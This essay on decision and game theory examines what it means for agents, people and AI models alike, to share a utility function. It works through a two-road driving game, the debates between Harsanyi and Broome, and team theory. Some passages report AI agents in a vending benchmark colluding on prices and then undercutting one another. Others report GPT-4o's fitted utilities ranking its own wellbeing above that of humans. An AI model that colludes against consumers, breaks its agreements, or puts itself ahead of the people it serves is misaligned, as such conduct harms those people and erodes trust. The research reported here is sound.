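# Shared and Divergent Utility Functions Among Agents

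## Utility functions and what it means to share one

In decision theory and game theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent likes better. The agent chooses so as to maximize the expected value of that number. An agent here is anything that makes choices towards some end, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The number represents only the agent's preferences, although the word "utility" suggests usefulness or pleasure. Someone who cares only about other people's welfare also has a utility function, with high numbers for outcomes in which those people do well.

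When several agents act in the same situation, the simplest assumption is that they all maximise the same utility function. This makes analysis much easier because no agent has a reason to mislead or obstruct another. Whether the assumption holds in a given case depends first on what it means for two agents to have the same utility function, which is less obvious than it looks.

### Where the numbers come from

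The least demanding kind of utility function records only the order of an agent's preferences. For a finite list of options, such a function exists whenever the preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (an agent that likes B at least as well as A, and C at least as well as B, also likes C at least as well as A). Any numbers in the right order will do, so their averages can't be used to rank gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a 50–50 gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first.

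Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got more than a ranking out of preferences by asking about preferences between gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We then offer this person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery ticket that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until the person has no preference between the two. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on this person's utility scale. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 3/4, which is also the expected utility of the ticket: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

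The person's preferences did not require these particular numbers, 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff. If we assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff instead, Bangkok moves from 0.75 to 4, and the new function u′ = 4u + 1 leads to the same choices as the old one. In general, two functions u and u′ represent the same preferences over gambles if and only if u′ = au + b, where a and b are constants and a is positive. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Their zeros and degree sizes differ, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

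Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent has a utility function of this kind exactly when its preferences over lotteries meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity, and independence. Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked from worst to best, some lottery between the worst and the best is as good as the middle one. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, mixing the same chance of a third option into both leaves B at least as good.

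People do not always meet these conditions. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices like the following. The first is between $2,400 for certain and a draw from a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain money. The second choice removes from both options the $2,400 that those 66 tickets would have paid, which leaves a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 or a 33 per cent chance of $2,500. Many people who took the certain money now choose the chance of $2,500. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, taking the certain money requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be larger than 0.33 × u($2,500), and choosing the chance of $2,500 requires it to be smaller, so no utility function fits both choices. Decision theorists disagree about whether the fault lies with the people or with Independence, but in either case, assuming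 that two agents share a utility function includes assuming that each of them has one.

### Why utilities do not simply add up

The free choice of zero and unit causes no problems for a single agent, but it does when we want to add one agent's utility to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the holiday example to two people who both rank the cities in the order above and both treat Bangkok as equal to a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Their preferences don't determine whether sending one to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok would produce the same total utility as doing the reverse. One may love Cardiff while the other merely finds it the least bad option, and they would still make the same choice in every lottery.

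Adding up the agents' utilities therefore requires a further assumption that puts them on a common scale. One could assume, for instance, that the distance from worst to best outcome counts the same for everybody, or look for independent evidence of how strongly each person feels. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether such comparisons between people have any sound basis. Deciding whether two agents *share* a utility function, however, does not require a common scale, only a comparison of how they rank outcomes and gambles.

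### Same ranking, same wording, same instruction

In the strict sense, two agents share a utility function when they rank all outcomes alike, including gambles. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, use the standard test that preferences are the same if and only if one agent's function is a positive affine transformation of the other's. The numbers need not match. Agents who rank every certain outcome alike can still rank gambles differently. For example, two friends planning a trip might both put Cardiff first, Bangkok next and Amsterdam last. One values Bangkok as much as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, while the other values it only as much as a 1/4 chance. If a travel agent offers them a mystery tour with even odds of Cardiff and Amsterdam, the first friend would rather have Bangkok and the second would rather have the tour.

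People also say that two agents "want the same thing" when the agents would only describe their aims in the same words. Kant repeats an old joke about this in *The Critique of Practical Reason*. Francis I of France pledged to the Emperor Charles V, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also", and both wished for Milan. Each ruler's objective was "that I should have Milan", and only one of them could have it, so their aims conflicted. Kant was arguing that the desire for happiness can't serve as a universal practical law just because everyone has it. Each person's happiness is a different object, and although different people's private aims may happen to fit together, nothing guarantees that they will.

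An objective that refers to its holder is self-regarding. Philosophers distinguish "agent-relative" reasons from "agent-neutral" ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a reason is agent-relative, roughly, if the principle behind it refers back to the agent who has it. "Promote your own welfare" is such a principle, which makes egoism agent-relative, whereas "promote welfare, no matter whose" is agent-neutral. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* contrasts egoism, which gives each person a distinct aim, with simple consequentialism, which gives everyone the common aim of bringing about as much good as possible. Mathematically, a self-regarding objective is a formula such as "maximise the payoff of player *i*", which gives a different utility function for each player substituted for *i*.

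In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from the AI safety company Andon Labs, an AI model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives the score as the agent's own money balance at the end. In the competitive version, which Futurism describes, every agent has its own machine at the same location. The same scoring rule applies to all of them, but they are rivals because each is scored on its own balance. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a run with three models that could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Both moves make sense for an agent that wants a large balance of its own, since high prices help every seller and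 undercutting helps the seller who does it. The score shows only what the test counted as success, and a model's actual preferences, if it has any, could be different.

Giving agents the same instruction does even less to guarantee a shared utility function than wording their aims identically. "Earn as much as you can" directs each agent to its own earnings, and even an instruction that mentions nobody can produce different rankings. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, consider commuters who can take a taxi, at a cost of 20 and a travel time of 10, or a train, at a cost of 5 and a time of 30. Suppose a company tells two booking programs to get the same visitor across town quickly and cheaply. A program that adds cost and time scores the taxi at 30 and the train at 35, where lower is better, and books the taxi. A program that counts cost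 double scores the taxi at 50 and the train at 40, and books the train. Both programs followed the instruction, which named two objectives but didn't set their weights. As Rădulescu and colleagues stress, agents can weigh the same objectives by different utility functions.

An agent's explicit objective is what someone tells, trains or programs it to maximise. Agents with different explicit objectives may still rank outcomes the same way. A football coach, for example, gives the goalkeeper and the striker quite different instructions, but both players want the team to win. Agents may also have the same explicit objective and rank outcomes differently.

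### The two-road game

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of choices for each player, and a utility function for each player over the possible combinations of choices. Unlike in an ordinary maximisation problem, no player controls everything the result depends on. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, the players are two self-driving cars, which we'll call drivers. Each chooses a route for its passenger, either A (the Autobahn) or B (the beachfront). Road A is worth 6 to a driver and road B is worth 2. If both drivers choose the same road, congestion lowers each driver's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. That gives the following payoffs, with driver 1's first in each pair.

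| | Driver 2 takes A | Driver 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Driver 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists sort games by how the players' payoffs relate. In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same payoff in every outcome. Researchers who train several AI agents together call this the cooperative setting, and Rădulescu and colleagues give urban traffic control as an example. In a constant-sum game, such as Go, one player's gain is always the other's equal loss. These games are called "zero-sum" when the constant is zero. The games in between are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Sourbut and colleagues place common-interest and zero-sum games at the two ends of a spectrum and offer a measure of where a given game falls on it.

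The two-road game is a mixed-motive game because both drivers want to avoid meeting on road B, but each wants to have road A alone. It is not a common-payoff game, because a split gives one driver 6 and the other 2, and it is not a constant-sum game, because the payoffs add up to 6, 8 or 0 depending on the drivers' choices.

Suppose first that the drivers have self-regarding objectives, so each cares only about its own payoff. If driver 2 takes A, driver 1 gets 3 on A and 2 on B. If driver 2 takes B, driver 1 gets 6 on A and 0 on B. Road A is better for driver 1 in both cases, and the same is true for driver 2, so both take A and get 3 each. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Total welfare, the sum of the two payoffs, is 6. We add them here by treating both as being on a common scale.

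Suppose both drivers instead have total welfare as their objective. The roads and the congestion are unchanged, but the game is now a common-payoff game, worth 6 to both drivers if they both take A, 8 if they split, and 0 if they both take B. Driver 1 no longer prefers A regardless of what driver 2 does. If driver 2 takes A, driver 1 does better to take B, which raises the total from 6 to 8. Splitting is best for both drivers, and both ways of splitting are Nash equilibria, but their common objective doesn't determine which of them should take B. If each driver leaves A to the other, both take B and the total is 0.

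The drivers can thus miss the total of 8 for different reasons. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two welfare-minded drivers who collide on road B have miscoordinated, and better signalling might be all they need. Two self-regarding drivers on road A are in conflict, even though they understand each other. Making each car serve its own passenger more faithfully would not help, because a car that cares only about a passenger who wants the fast road will take it. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning AI agents with the people they act for does not prevent conflict when those people's interests diverge.

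The comparison of 6 with 8 rests on the common scale, and it is easy to see how much. Multiply driver 2's payoffs by ten, which changes nothing about driver 2's preferences. Both drivers taking A now gives 3 and 30, a total of 33. Sending driver 2 to the beachfront gives 6 and 20, a total of only 26, and sending driver 1 there gives 2 and 60, a total of 62. One of the two splits has become worse than the traffic jam. The Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is where it was, since each driver compares only its own numbers with one another. (Adding a constant to driver 2's payoffs would have raised every total equally and left their order alone. It is the unit that matters here, rather than the zero.)

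Pareto-optimality does not depend on the scale either. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change can make one agent better off without making another worse off. In the two-road game, this rules out only the outcome in which both drivers take B. Both drivers taking A is Pareto-optimal even though splitting produces a higher total, because splitting raises the payoff of the driver who stays on A from 3 to 6 but lowers that of the driver who moves to B from 3 to 2. Self-regarding drivers could therefore gain 2 in total by splitting, but they would also have to settle who gets what, and the driver who is to take B has no reason to agree without getting something in return.

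If the drivers agree to let a fair coin decide who takes B, each expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 before the toss, which both prefer to 3. Once the coin has landed, however, the loser can still get 3 instead of 2 by turning onto the Autobahn.

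## Whether people and AI systems have the same utility function

The two drivers agree that the Autobahn is the better road but disagree about which of them should have it, so they don't share a utility function. Economists and philosophers have argued in several ways that people value the same things despite their apparent differences, and recent experiments suggest something similar about AI language models. Where these arguments and experiments succeed, they mostly establish the kind of agreement the drivers have, which is about what is better and not about who should have it.

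### Treating everyone's tastes as the same

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) assumed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and set out to explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. If one person goes to concerts and another to football matches, for example, they would look for a difference in the prices or incomes the two face, whereas economists usually conclude that the two have different tastes and stop there.

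In their model, a household combines its purchases with time and skill to produce "commodities", such as the appreciation of music, and gets utility from these rather than directly from the purchases. It maximises U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Z is the amount of one commodity. U is the same for everyone, but the cost of producing another unit of a commodity, its "shadow price", varies from person to person.

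Listening to music builds skill, so an experienced listener gets more appreciation out of an hour of it than a novice does. Suppose the experienced listener gets three units of appreciation from an hour of music and the novice gets one. Either would get four units of other enjoyment from an hour of watching football, and both value one unit of appreciation as much as two units of other enjoyment. An hour of music is then worth six units of other enjoyment to the experienced listener and two to the novice, so the experienced listener goes to a concert and the novice watches football. Their choices differ because of their training, even though their utility functions are identical.

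Stigler and Becker treat heroin as the reverse case. Past use reduces the euphoria a user can get from a dose, so euphoria becomes more expensive over time. If the user's demand for euphoria responds little to its price, the user takes more heroin but gets less euphoria. In their model, a tax should reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive drug only a little, but should have a larger effect on the use of something that grows more rewarding with practice.

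Stigler and Becker wrote that their thesis, that tastes are alike, cannot be proved directly, and that economists should adopt whichever view of tastes gives more useful results. This is a useful rule for research because it makes economists look for a price or a skill that explains behavior before they give up. But it is weak evidence about what people want, because one can always redescribe a difference in taste as a difference in some unmeasured skill. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in a paper also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, used Stigler and Becker's framework in a field experiment that changed the opportunities open to randomly chosen participants. They found considerable differences between individuals in risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence at a given time. A defender of common tastes could attribute those differences to the participants' histories,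 but anyone predicting how the participants will act together would still have to account for them.

Even if all households had the same utility function, their interests could still conflict, because each would apply it to its own music and its own euphoria. Two experienced listeners with identical tastes, for example, would be rivals for a single ticket.

### Putting the causes of taste into the description

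The economist John Harsanyi argued for a deeper sort of agreement. He wanted a way to compare one person's wellbeing with another's, which would supply the common scale that ordinary preferences lack. (His better-known theorem on weighted sums of utilities does not depend on this argument.)

The argument concerns "extended preferences", which *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) introduces with an example of two diners. Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Each can also compare being Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating meat with being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating fish. The two would order different meals, but they might rank these combinations of person, tastes and meal the same way. The economists Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow held that everyone has the same extended preferences. Arrow's list of goods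 included "not only the wine but the ability to enjoy and discriminate".

Harsanyi reasoned that differences in what people want have causes, such as upbringing, education or biology. If φ is a full list of these causes, anyone with the same φ would have the same preferences, so a single function U(x; φ) describes everybody's preferences over the outcomes x. If we then make the outcomes detailed enough to include the causes, people seem to have nothing left to differ over, and the universal function seems to express a universal preference.

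Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, located the mistake in the last step. U(x; φ) is one function, but it represents a separate ranking of outcomes for each value of φ. Similarly, one book can list every country's speed limit without there being a worldwide speed limit. "Maximise the payoff of player *i*" is also one formula, but it gives each player a separate goal.

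Broome shows with an example why the separate rankings can't simply be merged. Suppose a person's preferences between comfort (c) and excitement (e) depend on age (t), according to

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

For a life with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from about 3.81 at age 30 to 3.97 at age 70 (using natural logarithms). This might suggest that the person would prefer to be older. But at any given age we can multiply U by 100/t without changing how the person ranks comfort against excitement, which gives

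V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

V falls from about 12.70 to 5.68 over the same forty years. Both functions represent the same preferences at every age, but one rises while the other falls, so we can't infer from either whether the person likes getting older. Age explains the person's preferences, which are about something else.

Something that shapes a person's values can also be something the person cares about. For example, a person's values are shaped by the education they had, but they can also have preferences about other educations they imagine having. Describing those imagined lives in more detail doesn't change how their actual education shaped them. Broome prefers being an academic with an academic's values to being a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. Broome knows that a financial adviser's life would bring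 different values, but still has to compare the two lives using the values he has now.

Broome found another argument mixed in with the causal one. If Ann took on every characteristic of Bob, nothing of her own personality would remain, so the life would be exactly as good for her as it is for Bob, and as good for anyone else who took it on. Since people prefer what would be better for them, everyone should rank such lives alike. Broome accepts all of this except the premise that people prefer what would be better for them. People make mistakes and lack information, so the premise should be limited to rational, well-informed preferences. Arrow and Harsanyi both accepted this limit on their conclusion.

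### Whether reflection would bring values together

The weaker claim, that people would agree if they were rational and knew the facts, has some support, because many disagreements are about means. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he mistakenly believes it works better than medicine A. Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences as those the person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Ron's informed preference is for A, so a doctor who prescribes A does not disagree with Ron's ultimate goal.

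Harsanyi also thought that people have much the same basic desires, including comfort, security, health, friendship, knowledge and worthwhile achievement. But in the same paper he says that even informed preferences are often very different. People with the same desires give them different priorities, for instance when dividing their time between work and family. Correct information is the same for everyone, so it cannot explain the differences that remain. Harsanyi traces these to innate drives, which probably vary little, and to life experience and social influence, which can vary a great deal. He imagines a gifted young man choosing between mathematics and history. Facts about his abilities and the job market can correct his choice, but no fact shows that he ought to want the mathematician's life more.

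These are ordinary preferences, about one's own career and time. People who differ in them could in principle still agree in their extended preferences, and whether reflection would lead them to agree depends on what makes a life good. If only happiness mattered, for example, each life would contain some quantity of it, and two people who ranked a pair of lives differently could not both be right. Broome suspects that Arrow and Harsanyi assumed something like this. Broome instead holds that there are several kinds of good and no objective scale that fully ranks amounts of one against amounts of another. The academic gives more weight to adding to knowledge and the financial adviser to living well, and neither need be irrational or misinformed.

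Greaves and Lederman reach the same conclusion, taking rationality to require such things as transitive preferences. They find that even a more modest kind of agreement could fail, because people who imagine being a banker, with a banker's tastes, could still rank the banker's options differently from the banker. For example, an academic might think so little of those tastes as to prefer that, if he or she ever had them, he or she should still work in a university and be frustrated.

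A stronger notion of rationality could force agreement, for example by requiring people to prefer whatever they believe to be better. Greaves and Lederman think that anyone who wants to explain wellbeing by preferences should reject such a requirement, because it makes preferences depend on beliefs about what is better, when what is better was supposed to depend on preferences. Someone who believes in objective value on other grounds would not face this difficulty and would have more reason to expect convergence.

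Even if people agreed completely on extended preferences, they would not have a common objective. Greaves and Lederman represent an extended alternative as a pair (x, i), where x is a possible world and i is the person whose place in it one imagines occupying. Let x be the world where driver 1 has the Autobahn and driver 2 the beachfront, and y the world where they have swapped. Both drivers could agree that (x, 1) and (y, 2) are good places to be and that (x, 2) and (y, 1) are worse, but driver 1 would still want x and driver 2 would still want y. The agreement would let them compare their payoffs, so they could work out that a split is worth 8 in total, but it would give neither of them a reason to take road B.

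### Why agreeing about the facts is not enough

The game theorist Robert Aumann's theorem that people cannot "agree to disagree" is about probabilities, not utility functions. A person's prior is the probability they assign to an event before receiving any private information, and their posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

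To sketch the proof, let M be the set of possibilities that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. Person 1's private information divides M into smaller sets. Because it is common knowledge that person 1 gives the event probability q₁, the event has probability q₁ within each of these sets, and therefore within M. The same reasoning for person 2 shows that the event has probability q₂ within M. Both people started from the same prior, so they assign the event the same probability within M, and q₁ = q₂.

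This argument doesn't involve preferences. If the drivers share a prior and their estimates of the chance of roadworks on the Autobahn become common knowledge, those estimates will be the same, but both drivers will still want to take the Autobahn if the chance is low.

Agreement about facts can even lower the total payoff. Suppose driver 2 wrongly believes that the beachfront is the fast road, with the payoffs of A and B reversed. Driver 2 takes B and driver 1 takes A, for a total of 8. When driver 2 learns the truth, both take A and the total falls to 6, because driver 2 gains 1 and driver 1 loses 3. Their objectives conflicted all along, but driver 2's mistake had kept them on different roads.

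### How much people's preferences differ

In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk and colleagues measured the preferences of roughly 80,000 people in 76 countries. They asked respondents to choose between a sum of money today and a larger one in twelve months, and adjusted the later sum over five questions to find where each person would switch. A similar series asked respondents to choose between a sure payment and a 50 per cent chance of a larger one. Other questions asked how much of an unexpected €1,000 they would donate, or how willing they were to punish unfair treatment. The researchers had chosen and weighted the questions by how well the answers predicted choices in experiments with real rewards.

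They then split the variation between individuals into variation between countries' averages and variation among people in the same country.

| Trait | Variation between countries | Variation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% | 93.0% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 91.8% |

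For each trait, about four fifths of the pairwise comparisons between countries showed a statistically significant difference in averages. But only a tenth of the variation lies between countries, so the squared difference between two people from the same country is on average about 90 per cent of that between two people drawn from the whole sample. Knowing that two people share a nationality therefore does little to help predict whether they are similarly willing to take risks or wait.

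Some of the variation within countries must be noise, since a person may answer differently on another day. Falk and colleagues consider a pessimistic case in which only a third of the measured variation is real. The share of variation between countries would then be about three times as large, ranging from 21 per cent for punishing unfairness to about 40 per cent for patience. Most of the variation would still be among people in the same country.

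Between 1981 and 2022, countries diverged on values emphasising tolerance and self-expression, most sharply between high-income Western countries and the rest of the world. This is evidence against expecting societies to agree automatically as they grow richer and more connected. People might still converge on reflection, because the trend doesn't test what they would want if they were fully informed.

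Most of the traits in the table also don't directly describe a utility function over outcomes. Falk and colleagues point out that trust is partly a belief about other people. Patience and risk taking describe how someone trades off their own money against time or chance, so two equally patient people can still each want the same money for themselves.

### How alike language models' answers are

One might expect the utility functions of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to differ less than those of people, since developers train the models on overlapping collections of text. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to measure the utility functions of 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two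 descriptions at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

The researchers showed each selected pair in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would come out as choosing each option half the time rather than as having strong preferences. Asking about every pair would have been expensive, so they used a procedure to select the comparisons likely to be most informative.

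To turn the answers into utilities they used a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies around an average. For outcome x the average is μ(x) and the variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. A close match means that a single ranking, with some noise, accounts for most of the model's answers.

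The match improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The largest models had cyclic preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in less than 1 per cent of sampled triples. The more capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results.

The researchers then compared models with one another. They treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of lists, which is 1 when two lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. If both lists have an average of zero, the similarity is 1 exactly when one list is a positive affine transformation of the other, which is the standard test for identical preferences. Models with higher MMLU scores had more similar utilities. The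 researchers also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score, calculated the standard deviation of the five utilities for each outcome, and averaged the results. This average fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.976.

That figure is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. Neighbouring groups share most of their members, which smooths the trend and strengthens the correlation. A correlation near −100 per cent also shows only that the spread falls steadily, not that it ends up small. The weaker models also gave less consistent answers. If two models answer almost at random, their fitted utilities will differ even when neither has settled preferences. Part of the apparent convergence may therefore reflect less noise in the stronger models' answers.

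The results on politics are harder to explain away in this way. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare 150 proposals for US policy and plotted the resulting utilities alongside those of politicians simulated by a language model. Large models from several developers, including GPT-4o, Grok 2, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, clustered in a small part of the simulated politicians' range.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training text causes the convergence. In *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, Sainath (2026) found some support for this by applying the same kind of utility model to three small language models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models made choices involving 15 demographic groups, defined by race, gender or both, and 8 areas of policy. All three produced a similar ranking, with marginalised groups at the top and dominant groups at the bottom. The ranking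 was present before developers trained the models to follow instructions, and that training made it several times stronger. The training text therefore appears to determine which groups the models favour, while later training has a large effect on how strongly they favour them. Neither experiment included the frontier models of 2026, which are far ahead of the strongest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested.

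A more basic doubt is whether forced choices measure preferences at all. The prompt introduces the two options as "observations about the state of the world", so a model could take the question to be which news is more welcome rather than which outcome to bring about. News that a hospital has saved a hundred patients from an epidemic implies that there was an epidemic, so someone who fully supports saving the patients might still be happier not to hear it. The model must also answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and this may change what it chooses. Wording is also a problem, because "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" can refer to the same people. If a model values them differently, the numbers it assigns reflect the wording more than the people.

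Mazeika and colleagues have evidence that the rankings are not just an artifact of the prompt. In larger models, they could predict the fitted utilities fairly well from the model's internal activity. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and found that the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The rankings therefore partly predict the models' open-ended answers, but this doesn't show how the models act, which is what matters to people who want to know whether AI agents will cooperate.

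### Similar answers and different tasks

Some of the 500 outcomes mention nobody in particular, such as physicists discovering a new fundamental particle. Two models that rank this highly favour the same event. Other outcomes refer to the model that is answering, so two models that rank "You receive $5,000" highly each favour their own gain. The similarity measure does not distinguish between these cases, so two models could have a similarity of 1 and still be rivals for a single payment of $5,000. The answers about policy are better evidence of a shared ranking, because abolishing the federal death penalty is the same event whichever model is answering.

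The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers about wellbeing are self-regarding. They place its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American and above that of another AI agent. Taken at face value, this means two copies of GPT-4o would give identical answers but each would put itself first, so their identical answers would be no reason to expect them to want the same outcome. The doubts about forced choices apply here too, and the answers may not predict how the copies would behave.

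The models in these experiments only had to answer, whereas an AI agent in use normally has a task. Suppose two copies of one model drive the two cars, each instructed to get its own passenger the best road. The copies would rank all 500 outcomes alike, but if they follow their instructions, both take the Autobahn. If both were instead instructed to maximise the passengers' total, they would have a reason to take different roads. Their stated values are the same in both cases, so the instructions determine whether their objectives conflict. The vending-machine agents were likewise rivals because of how the benchmark scored them, and agreeing more about particle physics or the death penalty would not have changed the scoring.

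Common values could still matter where a task leaves room for them, or where a model gives them priority over its task. Two copies that both refuse to endanger pedestrians will both slow down at a crossing, whatever their passengers want. A questionnaire given to models without instructions can't measure how often this happens when models have instructions. An experimenter would need to give copies of the same model compatible tasks in one condition and incompatible tasks in another, and see which of their stated values still affected what they did.

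## What a shared objective settles and what it leaves unsolved

Two drivers who really do maximise the passengers' total have no reason to work against each other, but they still have to decide who takes which road. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, and computer scientists encountered it again when they tried to program groups of robots. Recent experiments also show that telling AI agents to pursue a common objective doesn't always get them to do it.

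### Teams

Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began the mathematical study of organisations with a particularly simple kind, the team. He and Roy Radner later wrote the standard book on the subject, *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Two clerks selling seats on the same flight are a team if both want the plane full but not overbooked, and each knows only about the customers at their own desk.

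Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, write the problem as follows. Member *i* receives information zᵢ and takes the action uᵢ = γᵢ(zᵢ). Here γᵢ is a decision rule, which fixes in advance what the member will do for each thing it might observe. A single function J(γ₁, …, γₙ) gives the expected payoff of the whole team, and the problem is to find the combination of rules, or joint plan, that makes J as large as possible. (Ho and Chu treat J as a cost and minimise it, which comes to the same thing.)

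Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, imagine an engineer who sets up an automated system to run a number of factories, with each manager as a computer to be programmed. This is legitimate because, as Groves (1973) explains in *Incentives in Teams*, a standard team problem contains no conflict of interest and therefore no incentive problem, so nobody needs to be persuaded to follow the plan.

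A shared objective removes the two drivers' difficulty with the coin toss. A driver who cares about the total isn't tempted to turn onto the Autobahn after losing, since that would lower the total from 8 to 6. Neither driver has a reason to lie. If one reports an accident on road A, the other can take the report as honest, though it might still be mistaken.

### The best plan and the worse equilibria beside it

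When all agents receive the same payoff, the best joint plan is always a Nash equilibrium. Let s* be a joint plan with the highest possible payoff. If one agent changes its part of s*, the result is another joint plan, whose payoff can't be higher than that of s*. The agent's own payoff is the team's payoff, so the agent can't gain from the change. The argument fails for self-regarding drivers because a driver can raise its own payoff while lowering the total, as the driver on road B does by moving to A.

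A Nash equilibrium need not maximize the shared objective, because it only has to do at least as well as the plans that change one agent's part. Suppose a flood closes the beachfront one day in four, and a driver who goes there on such a day has to turn back and gets −4 instead of 2. Driver 1 has a radio and knows each morning whether the road is open, but Driver 2 doesn't. Both still want the highest total.

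| Joint plan | Total when B is open | Total when B is closed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 2 always takes A; driver 1 takes B when it is open and A otherwise | 8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Driver 1 always takes A; driver 2 always takes B | 8 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Both always take A | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The plan worth 6.5 is a Nash equilibrium. If driver 2 alone switches to road A, the average falls to 6. If driver 1 alone switches to road B, on any day, both drivers end up on the beachfront, which is worse still. To reach 7.5, they would have to change both parts of the plan at once. Two drivers who each adjust their own behaviour until they find no improvement could therefore stop at 6.5, even though they want exactly the same thing.

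Ho and Chu call a plan of this kind "member-by-member optimal" and note that this is necessary for the best plan but not sufficient. They also present a case, solved earlier by Radner, in which the worse equilibria disappear. In this case, the cost is a bowl-shaped quadratic function of the members' actions with a single lowest point, the uncertain quantities follow normal distributions, and no member's action affects what another member observes. The only member-by-member optimal plan is then the best plan, and each member's action is a linear function of its information. If one member's actions affect what another sees later, the cost function can lose this shape, and the result is then no longer guaranteed. The result also doesn't apply to the choice between the Autobahn and the beachfront, because a driver must take one road or the other and can't adjust the choice gradually.

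### Choosing among equally good plans

Without the flood, the two ways of splitting are equally good. A central planner could pick one and give each driver its instructions. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that treating a common-payoff game as a single decision over joint actions is correct for such a planner but wrong for agents that learn separately. This treatment gives the right value for the best outcome but ignores which best outcome each agent will aim for.

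We can work out what this costs two drivers who run the same program, see the same things and have no way of telling themselves apart. Both must then take road A with the same probability p. They meet on A with probability p², for a total of 6, and split with probability 2p(1 − p), for a total of 8. The expected total is

6p² + 16p(1 − p) = 16p − 10p²,

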